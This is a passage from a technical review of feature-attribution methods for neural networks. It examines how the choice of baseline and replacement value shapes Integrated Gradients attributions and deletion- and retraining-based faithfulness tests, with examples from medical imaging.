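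Haug and colleagues made a similar comparison on five tabular datasets, covering body movements, credit card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. They applied IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to a small neural network, and KernelSHAP to a support vector machine. They then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the loss in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The choice of baseline often made a large difference, though on the fraud data all the baselines did equally well.

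Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, and the most distant input often did little or no better than a random baseline on tabular data. Constant values, blur, Gaussian noise and the expectation over training records generally did better. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the data distribution, which fits most of their results. However, they had standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero represented an average record, and the good score for constant values doesn't support using zeros in the original units. Because table columns have no natural neighbours to blur across, they averaged blur over 1,000 random column orders, and it behaved almost exactly like a constant.

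These models are old and small, but the problem persists with newer attribution methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing IG's straight-line path with one that adds an image's dominant structure before its fine detail. The paper compares this method with IG and with Guided IG, which at each step changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. The scores below come from 500 ImageNet photographs and one network, ResNet18. Each is an insertion test score minus a deletion test score, so higher is better.

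| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Plain IG's score nearly doubles when the baseline changes from black (all zeros) to blurred. Guided IG scores well above plain IG with the black baseline but below it with the blurred one. Spectral IG ranks first with both of those baselines but falls 0.007 behind Guided IG with the mean baseline. That gap is much smaller than the change in plain IG's score, and Kim and colleagues give no error bars for it, so it may be noise.

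The main comparison covers ten methods on ImageNet, and most of the path methods, including IG, start from a black image. IG scores 0.159 there with ResNet18. A score of 0.304 would have put it third, ahead of six methods designed to improve on it or on similar methods. This ranking is approximate because the two experiments may have used different photographs. Still, a comparison between a new method and IG with a black baseline may mostly measure how poorly that baseline suits the test.

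The experiments above all used photographs. Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot on text classification, where their new path did nearly as well as IG only at settings that make it almost a straight line, like IG's. A path or baseline that works well for images may not work for text, where even "average" has no obvious meaning.

Attributions are also sensitive to the choice of baseline on climate and brain data. Mamalakis and colleagues used baselines derived from climate data and found that both IG and DeepSHAP gave different attributions when the baseline changed. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review this study in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*.

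### Neutral baselines on the decision boundary

Morasso and colleagues propose choosing the baseline by the model's output for it. They argue that a baseline is by definition neutral, so the model's output for it should not favor any class. Such inputs lie on the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another. Izzo and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2020, but Haug and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it covered only certain networks and had no public code.

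Requiring a neutral baseline still leaves many to choose from. Suppose the clinic flags every patient who scores above 3.75. Every combination of glucose and age that scores exactly 3.75 is on the boundary. Our patient scores 3.9, slightly above it.

| Neutral baseline | Glucose attribution | Age attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose 5.5, age 50 | −0.25 | 0.4 |
| Glucose 5, age 62.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Glucose 4.7, age 70 | 0.15 | 0 |

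All three baselines are perfectly neutral and all three pairs of attributions add up to 0.15, but each pair gives the doctor a different explanation. A boundary baseline therefore needs a second rule for choosing which point on the boundary to use. An obvious rule is to choose the nearest point, but which point is nearest depends on the units for glucose and age.

Morasso and colleagues use an algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, that samples points on the boundary and then selects one for each input by a fixed criterion. They want the sign of an attribution to have a clear meaning. If a model separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, the sign should show whether a larger volume moves the prediction toward healthy or toward Alzheimer's.

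The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules this out in general for IG, but only if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A baseline on the decision boundary may avoid this problem if it is close to the patient, but when the model classifies a patient with great confidence, the boundary may be too far away.

The experiments behind this proposal use only synthetic data with few features, and image networks are likely to be harder. An invisible change can often make an image classifier switch classes, so the boundary point nearest to a scan may be the same scan with faint noise added. IG would then attribute the difference in output to the noise. This would correctly explain why the model was on one side of the boundary, but a radiologist could not use the explanation.

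### Counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline is a generated version of the same input without the feature of interest, such as a patient's X-ray altered to show no collapsed lung. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, make the most developed case for using such baselines in medicine.

Some diseases appear in the data as a weak or missing signal. Manometry records the pressure in the oesophagus while a person swallows, and some disorders appear as pressure that is too low or absent. In a pneumothorax, air collects around a collapsed lung and can appear as a dark area on an X-ray. A black baseline matches the diseased area in both cases, so IG gives little attribution to the area a doctor cares about.

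Geiger and colleagues use the term basic missingness for the usual requirement that the model detects no evidence of the disease in the baseline. Semantic missingness also requires the baseline to look like a real medical image and to be close to the patient's own image. A black image can meet the basic requirement, but it fails the semantic one because it doesn't look like a real X-ray. Another person's healthy X-ray also fails because it isn't close to the patient's own.

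#### Two propositions

Their first proposition concerns a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the input only in the diseased pixels and has a neutral prediction. With this baseline, IG assigns zero to every healthy pixel, and the attributions of the diseased pixels add up to the whole change in output. The proof needs only completeness and the rule that a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution.

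Because of that rule, IG with a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution. The same rule is an advantage here, because the pixels that get zero attribution are the healthy ones. But the zeros come from the baseline and would appear for any model, including one that uses those pixels.

Suppose an X-ray classifier detects disease only when an image contains both a lesion and the hospital's printed mark. Its output is lesion × mark, where each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. For an image with both, a counterfactual that removes the lesion but keeps the mark gives the lesion an attribution of 1 and the mark 0. The attribution map looks ideal, but the developer can't tell from it that the model needs the mark. The definition of a perfect counterfactual allows this because the difference in output between the two images comes only from the lesion.

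The second proposition deals with imperfect counterfactuals. Write CF* for the perfect counterfactual and b for any other baseline. Then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − CF*‖, where C = (L/2) × ‖x − CF*‖ + G

The left side is the distance between the attributions from b and the ideal ones. L limits how quickly the model's gradients can change as the input changes, and G is the largest gradient along the paths. Geiger and colleagues prove the bound by splitting the error into two parts. The first part arises because the paths from b and from CF* pass through different images, with different gradients. The paths start ‖b − CF*‖ apart and meet at the input, so they are half that distance apart on average, which gives the factor L/2. The second part arises because b and CF* have different pixel values, and it is at most G times the distance between them.

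This is only an upper bound on the error, so a closer baseline can still give worse attributions. In a linear model, for example, a baseline can differ enormously from CF* in pixels with zero weight and still give perfect attributions, while a baseline that is closer overall but differs in one important pixel gives wrong ones. Geiger and colleagues state the proposition correctly, but elsewhere in the paper they write as if it guaranteed that a closer baseline gives better attributions. In a deep network, L may also be so large that the bound is too high to be useful.

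In one experiment, researchers added a tumour-shaped object to half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it. For each altered scan, the original was therefore an exact counterfactual (CF*). As the researchers moved the baseline from CF* through generated approximations of it to a black image, the attributions matched the object less and less well.

#### Two ways to generate a healthy scan

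Nobody has the perfect counterfactual for a real patient, so Geiger and colleagues used two kinds of generator. One is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a scan into a short code and reconstructs the scan from it. A search then adjusts the code for up to 50 steps, until the classifier labels the reconstructed scan healthy with 99% confidence. This generator depends on the classifier it is meant to help explain, and it will remove whatever the classifier responds to, including a printed mark.

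The other generator is a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it step by step while steering towards a healthy image. It avoids that circularity because it doesn't use the classifier. But it learned what healthy scans look like from labelled scans, so if the mark appears mostly on diseased scans, it may learn to erase the mark too.

For the diffusion model, Geiger and colleagues also pull weakly changed areas of the generated scan back towards the original. This is common practice, but it brings the baseline closer to the input in those areas, which tends to reduce their attributions regardless of how the classifier uses them. Some of the improvement in the maps may come from this step.

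Generating one counterfactual took at most about 2.5 seconds. Training the VAE took about an hour or less for each data set, and training the diffusion model took between 11 and 41 hours.

#### Results on three kinds of scan

The evaluation used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax and 277 brain scans with a tumour, all with the diseased area outlined. The table shows the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline, for some of the baselines.

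| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones (white) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training samples (EG) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training samples (EG) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual from the VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual from the diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

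Replacing a black baseline with the best counterfactual lowers the share of attribution outside the outline from 0.85 to 0.72 on manometry, from 0.92 to 0.85 on X-rays and from 0.65 to 0.60 on brain scans. Most of the attribution still falls outside the outline, but this can be better than chance. If the outline fills 5% of the image, a map with the same value everywhere would put 95% of its attribution outside it.

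On X-rays, a simple blur scored 0.87, almost as good as the diffusion model and slightly better than the VAE. On a different measure of overlap, a plain white image tied with the best counterfactual. The generated X-rays may not have resembled healthy ones closely enough to do better. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each set of images was from real healthy scans. On X-rays, the distance was 414 for diseased scans and 388 for the VAE's counterfactuals, compared with only 21 between two groups of real healthy scans. On brain scans, the VAE reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291.

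The changes also extended beyond the lesion. On X-rays, the diffusion model changed pixels inside the outline about twice as much, on average, as pixels outside it. If the outline fills 5% of the image, about 90% of the total change lies outside it. These baselines are far from the perfect counterfactual of the first proposition.

Restricting EG's baseline pool to healthy people made almost no difference, which suggests that anatomy matters more here than whether the pool contains sick people. A black baseline clearly beat healthy controls on brain scans. Tumours are mostly bright on these scans, so black provides a strong contrast, and any black background gets no attribution. The manometry result fits the argument about missing features less well, because black should have been a poor choice where low pressure is a sign of disease, but it did slightly better than white.

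Geiger and colleagues also tried using the difference between the scan and its counterfactual directly as the explanation. This put between 87% and 97% of the total outside the outline, because generated scans differ from real ones throughout. IG weights each difference by how strongly the classifier responds to it, which filters out many changes that don't affect the prediction.

#### What the outlines can't settle

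An expert's outline marks where the disease is, so a map's overlap with it measures plausibility. Geiger and colleagues describe their attributions as more faithful, but one of their own experiments casts doubt on that. They confined the map from the black baseline to the lesion by setting everything outside the outline to zero. If the classifier relied on the lesion, removing the pixels this map ranks highest should have quickly lowered the classifier's confidence. This did not happen consistently on any of the three data sets.

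They suggest that the classifier may use information outside the outline, or that the altered images may be so unusual that its confidence drops for other reasons. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and they conclude that removal tests are not a good measure for their purpose.

The first explanation would also count against their own measure. If the classifier does use tissue outside the outline, some of the attribution there is correct, and a baseline that suppresses it makes the map less faithful. The results do show that counterfactual baselines produce maps that agree better with doctors. These maps are useful to someone who already knows that the classifier relies on the lesion and wants a clear picture of it, but risky for someone trying to find out what the classifier relies on.

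### Whether the model's output should matter

Morasso and colleagues choose a baseline whose output is neutral, and Geiger and colleagues accept neutrality as one of three conditions. Martino and Tschiatschek's method, *FRInGe*, also looks for a baseline at which the classes have nearly equal probabilities. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the neutrality condition. They hold that the user should choose the baseline by looking only at the input, and that any reasonable input will do. In their view, the attributions then explain the difference in output between the input and the baseline, whatever that difference is.

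Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in images and returns a class score and box coordinates for each one. It returns boxes and scores even for a completely black image. We can't expect any single input to give zero for the class score and all the coordinates at once, and a coordinate of zero isn't neutral anyway, because it marks the edge of the image. The requirement that a baseline give a near-zero output came from classifiers, and Cui and Fan are right that it doesn't apply to models like this.

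They also overstate the difficulty of working backwards from a desired output to an input, which they argue is almost impossible. The VAE search finds an input with a chosen output in a couple of seconds, though that input is not unique.

They say any baseline is acceptable but still prefer black for images, because people and models both take in an image through its pixel values, and the implicit reference for those is zero. The pneumothorax example shows the problem with this, since a radiologist sees a dark area on an X-ray as a finding rather than as nothing.

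They propose testing attributions by how closely their sum matches the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Neither this test nor the similar check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend can distinguish a good baseline from a bad one.

Cui and Fan have the better argument on the narrow point. IG is mathematically valid for any baseline, and only users who want to explain the whole prediction need a neutral one. But the model's output at the baseline still matters, because it determines how much of the prediction the attributions explain. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a disease probability of 0.95. With a boundary baseline at 0.5, the attributions explain the last 0.45, the rise from undecided to confident. With a healthy counterfactual at 0.01, they explain 0.94. With a baseline that still scores 0.9, they explain only 0.05, and the user needs to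 know that most of the prediction is unaccounted for.

Checking the model's output at the baseline can also reveal a shortcut. If a classifier relies entirely on the hospital's mark, a counterfactual that removes only the lesion will still get a high disease score. The user might not notice this problem from the heatmap alone.

### What medical and biological papers use

Geiger and colleagues describe zeros as the most commonly used baseline, but their survey of earlier medical work includes a few groups that tried alternatives. Dravid and colleagues trained a generator that stores anatomy and disease in separate codes, so setting the disease code to zero produces a healthy version of the same anatomy. Their path starts and ends at generated images, so the attributions explain a generated copy of the scan. Duell and colleagues used counterfactuals as baselines for tabular medical records.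 According to Geiger and colleagues, they took the counterfactual as given and did not compare it with other baselines.

Geiger and colleagues ran versions of both methods on their own scans, and neither method came close to the team's counterfactual baselines on all three data sets. The team wrote its own implementations and had to adapt Dravid's method to a different generator, so the comparison is not a fair test of the original.

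Morasso and colleagues report that Dolci and colleagues compared a black input with Gaussian, uniform and mixed noise in brain imaging, and found that the attributions depended on the choice. All four baselines came from computer vision, where such inputs are meaningless to a human observer. Morasso and colleagues caution that an input can look meaningless to people and pass the check for neutrality, yet different such inputs still give very different attributions. A clinician could argue about whether age-matched healthy volunteers are the right comparison for a brain scan, but would have little to say about noise.

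### Choosing and reporting a baseline

It helps to write the question as a comparison before computing anything. The second half of the comparison is then the baseline.

| Question | Suitable baseline | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this patient score above the clinic's average? | A random sample of the clinic's patients | Whether the sample is large enough for stable attributions |
| How does this patient differ from healthy people? | Healthy controls matched on age and sex | Whether remaining differences between the groups dominate |
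| What in this scan looks diseased to the model? | A healthy counterfactual of the same scan | Whether the disease score really falls, and what else the generator changed |
| What tipped the model towards this decision? | A nearby point on the decision boundary | Whether it is a possible patient, and whether other nearby points agree |
| Does the model use the printed mark? | The same scan with only the mark removed | Whether the edit left visible traces |

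For the last question, attributions add little. Running the model on both versions of the scan and comparing the outputs answers it directly.

Researchers should choose the baseline before they look at the heatmaps. Otherwise they could try several and keep the one whose maps agree best with the radiologist, which would make the maps look plausible but could hide evidence that the model relies on something unexpected. If they plan to evaluate the maps with a removal test, they should choose the test's replacement value separately, because a baseline similar to that value may have an unfair advantage.

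Repeating the analysis with a second defensible baseline takes little extra computation for most methods. Features that keep their sign and approximate rank under both baselines are safer to discuss. A change of sign isn't an error, as the clinic's patient shows, but researchers should report it in the paper rather than leave it for others to find when they try to reproduce the analysis.

A paper should give the baseline's values in original units, since "zero" means different things before and after standardisation. It should also give the model's output at the baseline. If the baseline is a pool of records, the paper should describe who is in the pool and how many samples the authors drew. If the baseline is generated, the paper should identify the data used to train the generator and state whether the generator used the classifier. All this can fit into a sentence or two. For the clinic's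 patient, the report might read: "Relative to 500 randomly chosen patients of this clinic (mean glucose 5.5 mmol/l, mean age 50, mean score 3.75), the patient's score of 3.9 is higher by 0.4 because of age and lower by 0.25 because of glucose."

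## Tests that remove features and watch the prediction

Deletion and insertion are the most popular tests of faithfulness, and several of the experiments on baselines used them or similar tests. If an attribution has found the features that a model uses, removing those features should change the model's output. The tests don't require anyone to outline a lesion or know the right answer in advance. But the tester has to replace the removed features with something, and choosing the replacement values raises the same problem as choosing a baseline.

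### How deletion and insertion work

For an image classifier, deletion goes like this:

1. Compute the attributions for one image and rank its pixels from highest to lowest.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 5%, with the replacement value.
3. Run the model and record its output for the class that the attributions explain.
4. Overwrite the next 5%, and repeat until none of the original image is left.
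5. Average the recorded outputs. This average is the area under the curve of output against share of pixels removed, and lower is better.

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9, and we remove the image a quarter at a time, starting with the quarter a heatmap ranks highest. If the outputs under one heatmap's order are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its deletion score is their average, 0.15. If another heatmap's order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.45, and the first heatmap counts as more faithful. The deletion score depends only on the order, so doubling the highest attribution would not change it.

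Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A larger area under the prediction curve is better. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that restoring the top 10% of pixels gives the same picture as deleting the bottom 90%. Insertion is therefore equivalent to deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first, as long as both tests use the same replacement values. In practice the values often differ. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use what they call the standard choice, which is zero for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

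### Two reasons for a falling output

If we paint black squares over the lungs in an X-ray and the pneumonia score falls, the score curve looks the same whether the squares hid the pneumonia or the score would have fallen wherever we painted them. The second explanation is possible because the classifier's training data contained no X-rays with black squares.

A speckled heatmap could also get a good deletion score simply because removing its pixels damages the image faster. The test removes dots scattered across the whole image, whereas with a smooth heatmap it removes one patch. Dots create many more artificial edges than a patch with the same number of pixels.

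Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, checked whether removal tests rank useless maps low. Alongside nine real attribution methods, they scored three dummies that don't use the model: random values, the output of an edge filter, and a smooth blob in the middle of the frame. On ResNet-50, deletion and a version of it that removes patches instead of pixels both gave the random map a good rank. None of the six faithfulness measures they tried ranked all three dummies consistently low across their networks and datasets.

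### Eleven replacement values

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) made the most direct study of the replacement value in *Back to the Baseline*. They scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion, on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a single ResNet50 network, with each of 11 replacement values. These included black, the mean, the median, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions of the image that keep only part of its frequency content. They kept the model and the heatmaps the same throughout.

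Deletion ranked the methods very differently depending on the replacement value, so someone could often have chosen a value that put a particular method first. Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on ResNet50, which seems to be a reason to prefer it. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, insertion was slightly unstable and deletion was as unreliable as before.

Picard and colleagues then checked how far the altered images were from the training data. They compared activations in the network's later layers and measured each altered image's distance to the nearest training image. They also identified the part of each test where 80% of the score accumulates. In the deletion test, that part consists mostly of images that still resemble the training data, while in the insertion test it consists mostly of out-of-distribution images.

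They argue that insertion begins with an image far outside the training data, and the methods that bring it back towards normal in the fewest steps score best. This would happen with almost any replacement value, so the ranking hardly changes. If they are right, insertion is stable because it measures much the same artefact each time, and its stability is not evidence that the top-ranked method is the most faithful.

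Combining the tests didn't help either. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and found that this ranked six attribution methods consistently. Picard and colleagues tried 12 methods and 10 replacement values and found that the combined ranking still depended on the replacement value. They suspect the earlier experiments lacked replacement values that remove a lot of information.

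### A linear model with two features

Picard and colleagues also argue that the problem arises in linear models, where we can work it out by hand. Their first proposition covers features replaced by zero. If feature i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, setting it to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The deletion score is lowest when the largest drops come first, so the best order ranks features by wᵢxᵢ. Gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients (IG) with a zero baseline all produce this order. So does RISE, which scores pixels by averaging the model's output over many randomly masked copies of the image.

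In their second proposition, they add random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of zeroing it. This changes the output by 0.5 × wᵢ on average, whatever the feature's value. They conclude that the best order ranks features by weight alone, as plain gradients do.

This conclusion has the wrong sign. Noise with a positive mean raises the output if the weight is positive, and a lower output gives a better deletion score. Ranking features by weight, largest first, therefore gives the worst possible deletion score on average. For example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 1.3 at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. The last row of the table adds a replacement that the proposition doesn't cover, an average record with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.9.

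| What the test does to a feature | Change in output from x₁ | Change in output from x₂ | Deletion score, x₁ first | Deletion score, x₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | −0.3 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Adds noise with mean 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Sets it to the average record | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The deletion scores here are sums over the two steps, as in the propositions, rather than averages. Zeroing changes the output most through x₂, while noise changes it most through x₁. A test that counted the size of the change, whether up or down, would therefore reverse its ranking when zeroing is replaced by noise. The deletion score as Picard and colleagues define it keeps the same ranking, since removing x₂ first gives the lower score in both rows.

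The replacement value can still decide which method scores best. When the replacement is the average record, removing x₁ first is better. Replacing feature i with a value rᵢ lowers a linear model's output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the feature's IG attribution with r as the baseline. So on a linear model, whichever method uses the test's replacement value as its baseline scores best in a deletion test. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, but it is a good reason to be suspicious when a paper uses black as both the baseline and the replacement value.

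### A replacement fitted to the network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value that removes information and keeps the image close to the training data. Among the existing options, they found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the images least like the training data. The network usually assigned a class confidently even when the whole image was made of replacement values. It may have learned to associate something with a grey rectangle that looks empty to a person.

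Filling the removed region with a plausible background from a generative model works only if the network being tested ignores the background, and whether it does is often what the user hoped to find out. Suppose the network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generator will probably paint in more snow, because the rest of the picture is snowy. If the test removes the dog, the generator paints snow there too, which adds evidence for a husky.

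They propose computing an "empty" image for each network. They fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset, then adjust the position of each frequency's pattern until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer's output then depends almost entirely on its biases. The resulting images looked very different across nine networks, which supports their view that no single image is empty for every model.

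This replacement gives a better trade-off than the others on their two measures. That is expected, because they measure information removal by how far the network's outputs shrink and strangeness by distance in the network's activations, and the optimisation works directly on those activations. The replacement is also empty only when the whole image is used. Nearly every step of a deletion test mixes the original with the replacement, and nothing keeps the activations of that mixture near zero.

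A better trade-off also doesn't mean that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct, since nobody knows the correct ranking for ResNet50. And because each network gets its own replacement, deletion scores can't easily be compared across networks. The fitted image seems worth adding to the replacement values that a careful test tries, but the test still needs to try several.

### Retraining after removal

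Hooker and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". If altered images confuse the model because it never saw any in training, one can train a new model on altered images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, such as 90%, with a constant.
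3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, with the original labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, for other attribution methods and for a random ranking.

A large fall in accuracy after the top-ranked pixels are removed is supposed to mean that the attribution method found the important ones. Hooker and colleagues retrained the model on the altered images, so that a fall in accuracy could no longer be due to the images being unfamiliar. They reported that many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

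However, after retraining, the test measures a different model. In the earlier example, a hospital stores body temperature twice. If a model relies only on the first copy, a faithful attribution ranks that copy first and gives the second no credit. When ROAR removes the first copy, the new model learns to use the second and accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures how informative the features are in the data, not how much the original model uses them.

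They also point out that the removed area can itself be informative. If a heatmap marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten digit, removing them leaves a digit-shaped hole filled with a constant value, and a retrained model can learn to recognize the digit from the hole's shape. Attributions depend on the original model's prediction, so the mask may reveal the predicted class even if every useful pixel is gone.

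#### Replacement values and the sign of attributions

Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD in 2022. It is designed to keep the altered images closer to the training data by using better replacement values. If the filled-in area is hard to distinguish from the rest of the image, the model is less likely to get information from the mask itself, so there is less need to retrain it. However, as the husky example shows, a replacement that blends in may also leave some of the evidence in place.

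Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, blame much of ROAR's bleak result on the sign of attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions, so pixels with strongly negative attributions stay. Suppose 100 training images contain stripes, 30 of them cats and 70 tigers. Stripes count against "cat" and in favour of "tiger". ROAR therefore leaves the stripes in the cat pictures and removes them from the tiger pictures. This raises the chance that a striped image is a cat from 30% to 100%, and the retrained model can classify those images perfectly. Cai and colleagues prove that this gain in information occurs under fairly mild conditions.

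They propose several alternatives:

| Test | What happens to the image | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Removes the highest attributions | Trained again from scratch |
| \|ROAR\| | Removes the largest attributions, whatever their sign | Trained again from scratch |
| KEAR | Keeps the highest attributions and removes the rest | Trained again from scratch |
| KAFT | Keeps the highest attributions and removes the rest | Fine-tuned briefly |
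| KAFT-C | Keeps the highest attributions and removes the rest | Only the last layer fine-tuned |
| \|RAFT-C\| | Removes the largest attributions, whatever their sign | Only the last layer fine-tuned |

In the tests that keep the features with the highest attributions, better attributions should lead to higher accuracy. KAFT-C runs about 100 times faster than KEAR because it uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training rounds.

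Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) and IG on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. All three methods did worse than random under ROAR, as in the 2019 results, with IG first on one dataset and last on another. IG came first on all three datasets under the tests that keep the highest attributions.

They treat this as a sign that the new tests work, because theory led them to expect IG to win. That reasoning is close to circular. Their IG baseline is also the value that the test substitutes for removed pixels, and the linear model above shows how such a match can favour a method. Cai and colleagues defend the match by arguing that an attribution makes sense only relative to its baseline. This is a fair point when checking IG on its own, but the match makes the comparison with plain gradients uneven, because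 they have no baseline.

In the larger experiments, a smoothed version of IG did best on ImageNet with ResNet50. Unexpectedly, on a transformer called SwinT, ordinary IG did barely better than random, whether pixels were kept or removed. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be saturated for most of the path, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the two features are equal all along IG's path, so both attributions are zero, although changing either feature alone would change the output.

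Fine-tuning only the last layer keeps the test closer to the original model, since the rest of the network can't learn to use new features. But those frozen layers still have to process images unlike any they were trained on, so KAFT-C loses part of the intended benefit of retraining. A mask that reveals the class also remains a problem for all six tests in the table.

### A breast MRI classifier

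Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how these choices affect results on medical data. They used 1,022 scans from a public breast MRI challenge, each showing one breast and labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a transformer on 792 scans and tested the heatmaps on 116. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, though it was better at separating malignant scans from the others (an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance).

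They compared four replacements. "Black" and "white" were constants outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and the third was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, works only for transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information among them. It leaves a patch out of that computation instead of painting over it. The table gives deletion scores for some of the methods; lower is better.

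| Heatmap | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random map. The random map's average confidence was 0.512 when the test left its patches out of the computation, but 0.355 when the test painted them black. Black patches apparently lower the classifier's confidence wherever they are, which hides any difference between good and bad heatmaps. Poolpol and colleagues describe this as a problem with fixed intensities in general, but white patches clearly distinguished Grad-CAM from the random map.

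They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their numbers support this less well. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, are the best two in every column. Their order changes, but their scores never differ by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals always overlap. There is a larger discrepancy between two of the paper's tables, which give another method, GMAR, deletion scores of 0.412 and about 0.445 for what appears to be the same test. The replacement does clearly affect whether the test can tell any method from chance.

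Some attention-based heatmaps are the same whichever class the user asks about, while methods such as Grad-CAM produce a different heatmap for each class. To compare the two types fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific heatmaps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was not clearly better than random. Much of its lead had come from information about the class. In a benchmark that mixes both types of method, that lead would look like a better ability to find important regions.

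The study recommends attention masking as the most principled replacement. Masking avoids the artificial edges created by painting over patches, and it gave the widest gap between real and random heatmaps. But a transformer trained on complete scans has no more experience with missing patches than with black ones, so its behaviour with missing patches also needs checking. The study covers one network and 116 test scans, and it would be useful to repeat the comparison on a stronger classifier.

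### Measures that disagree

Deletion is one of many ways to score an attribution. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use such measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They found no agreement on which ones to use. The choice would matter little if the measures mostly gave similar results.

Gevaert and colleagues tested whether these measures agree. They scored 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Besides deletion and insertion, they used Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of n pixels and checks whether the drop in output correlates with the sum of those pixels' attributions. Another measure was the number of pixels that had to be removed before the predicted class changed. Correlations between different measures were mostly low, so a method's faithfulness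 score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on another, even though all are meant to measure roughly the same thing.

One result from Gevaert and colleagues seems to contradict Picard and colleagues. Deletion scores with different replacement values correlated quite strongly on ImageNet, between 0.75 and 0.87. But Gevaert and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each attribution method and then averaged them, so they appear to have compared scores across images. Two replacement values can lead to high scores for a method on the same images and still rank the methods differently. When Stassin and colleagues compared average scores across methods, the agreement between some pairs of replacement values was below 0.2 for deletion, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. When whole patches were removed, agreement was consistently above 0.85.

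Rankings also changed from one dataset to another. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT attributions over several references and takes longer to compute. On ImageNet, it beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images by most measures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the two methods differed little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. The networks also differed, from a small one for the digits to ResNet18 for ImageNet, so the dataset may not be the only cause. Either way, a ranking from photographs is weak evidence for choosing a method for chest X-rays.

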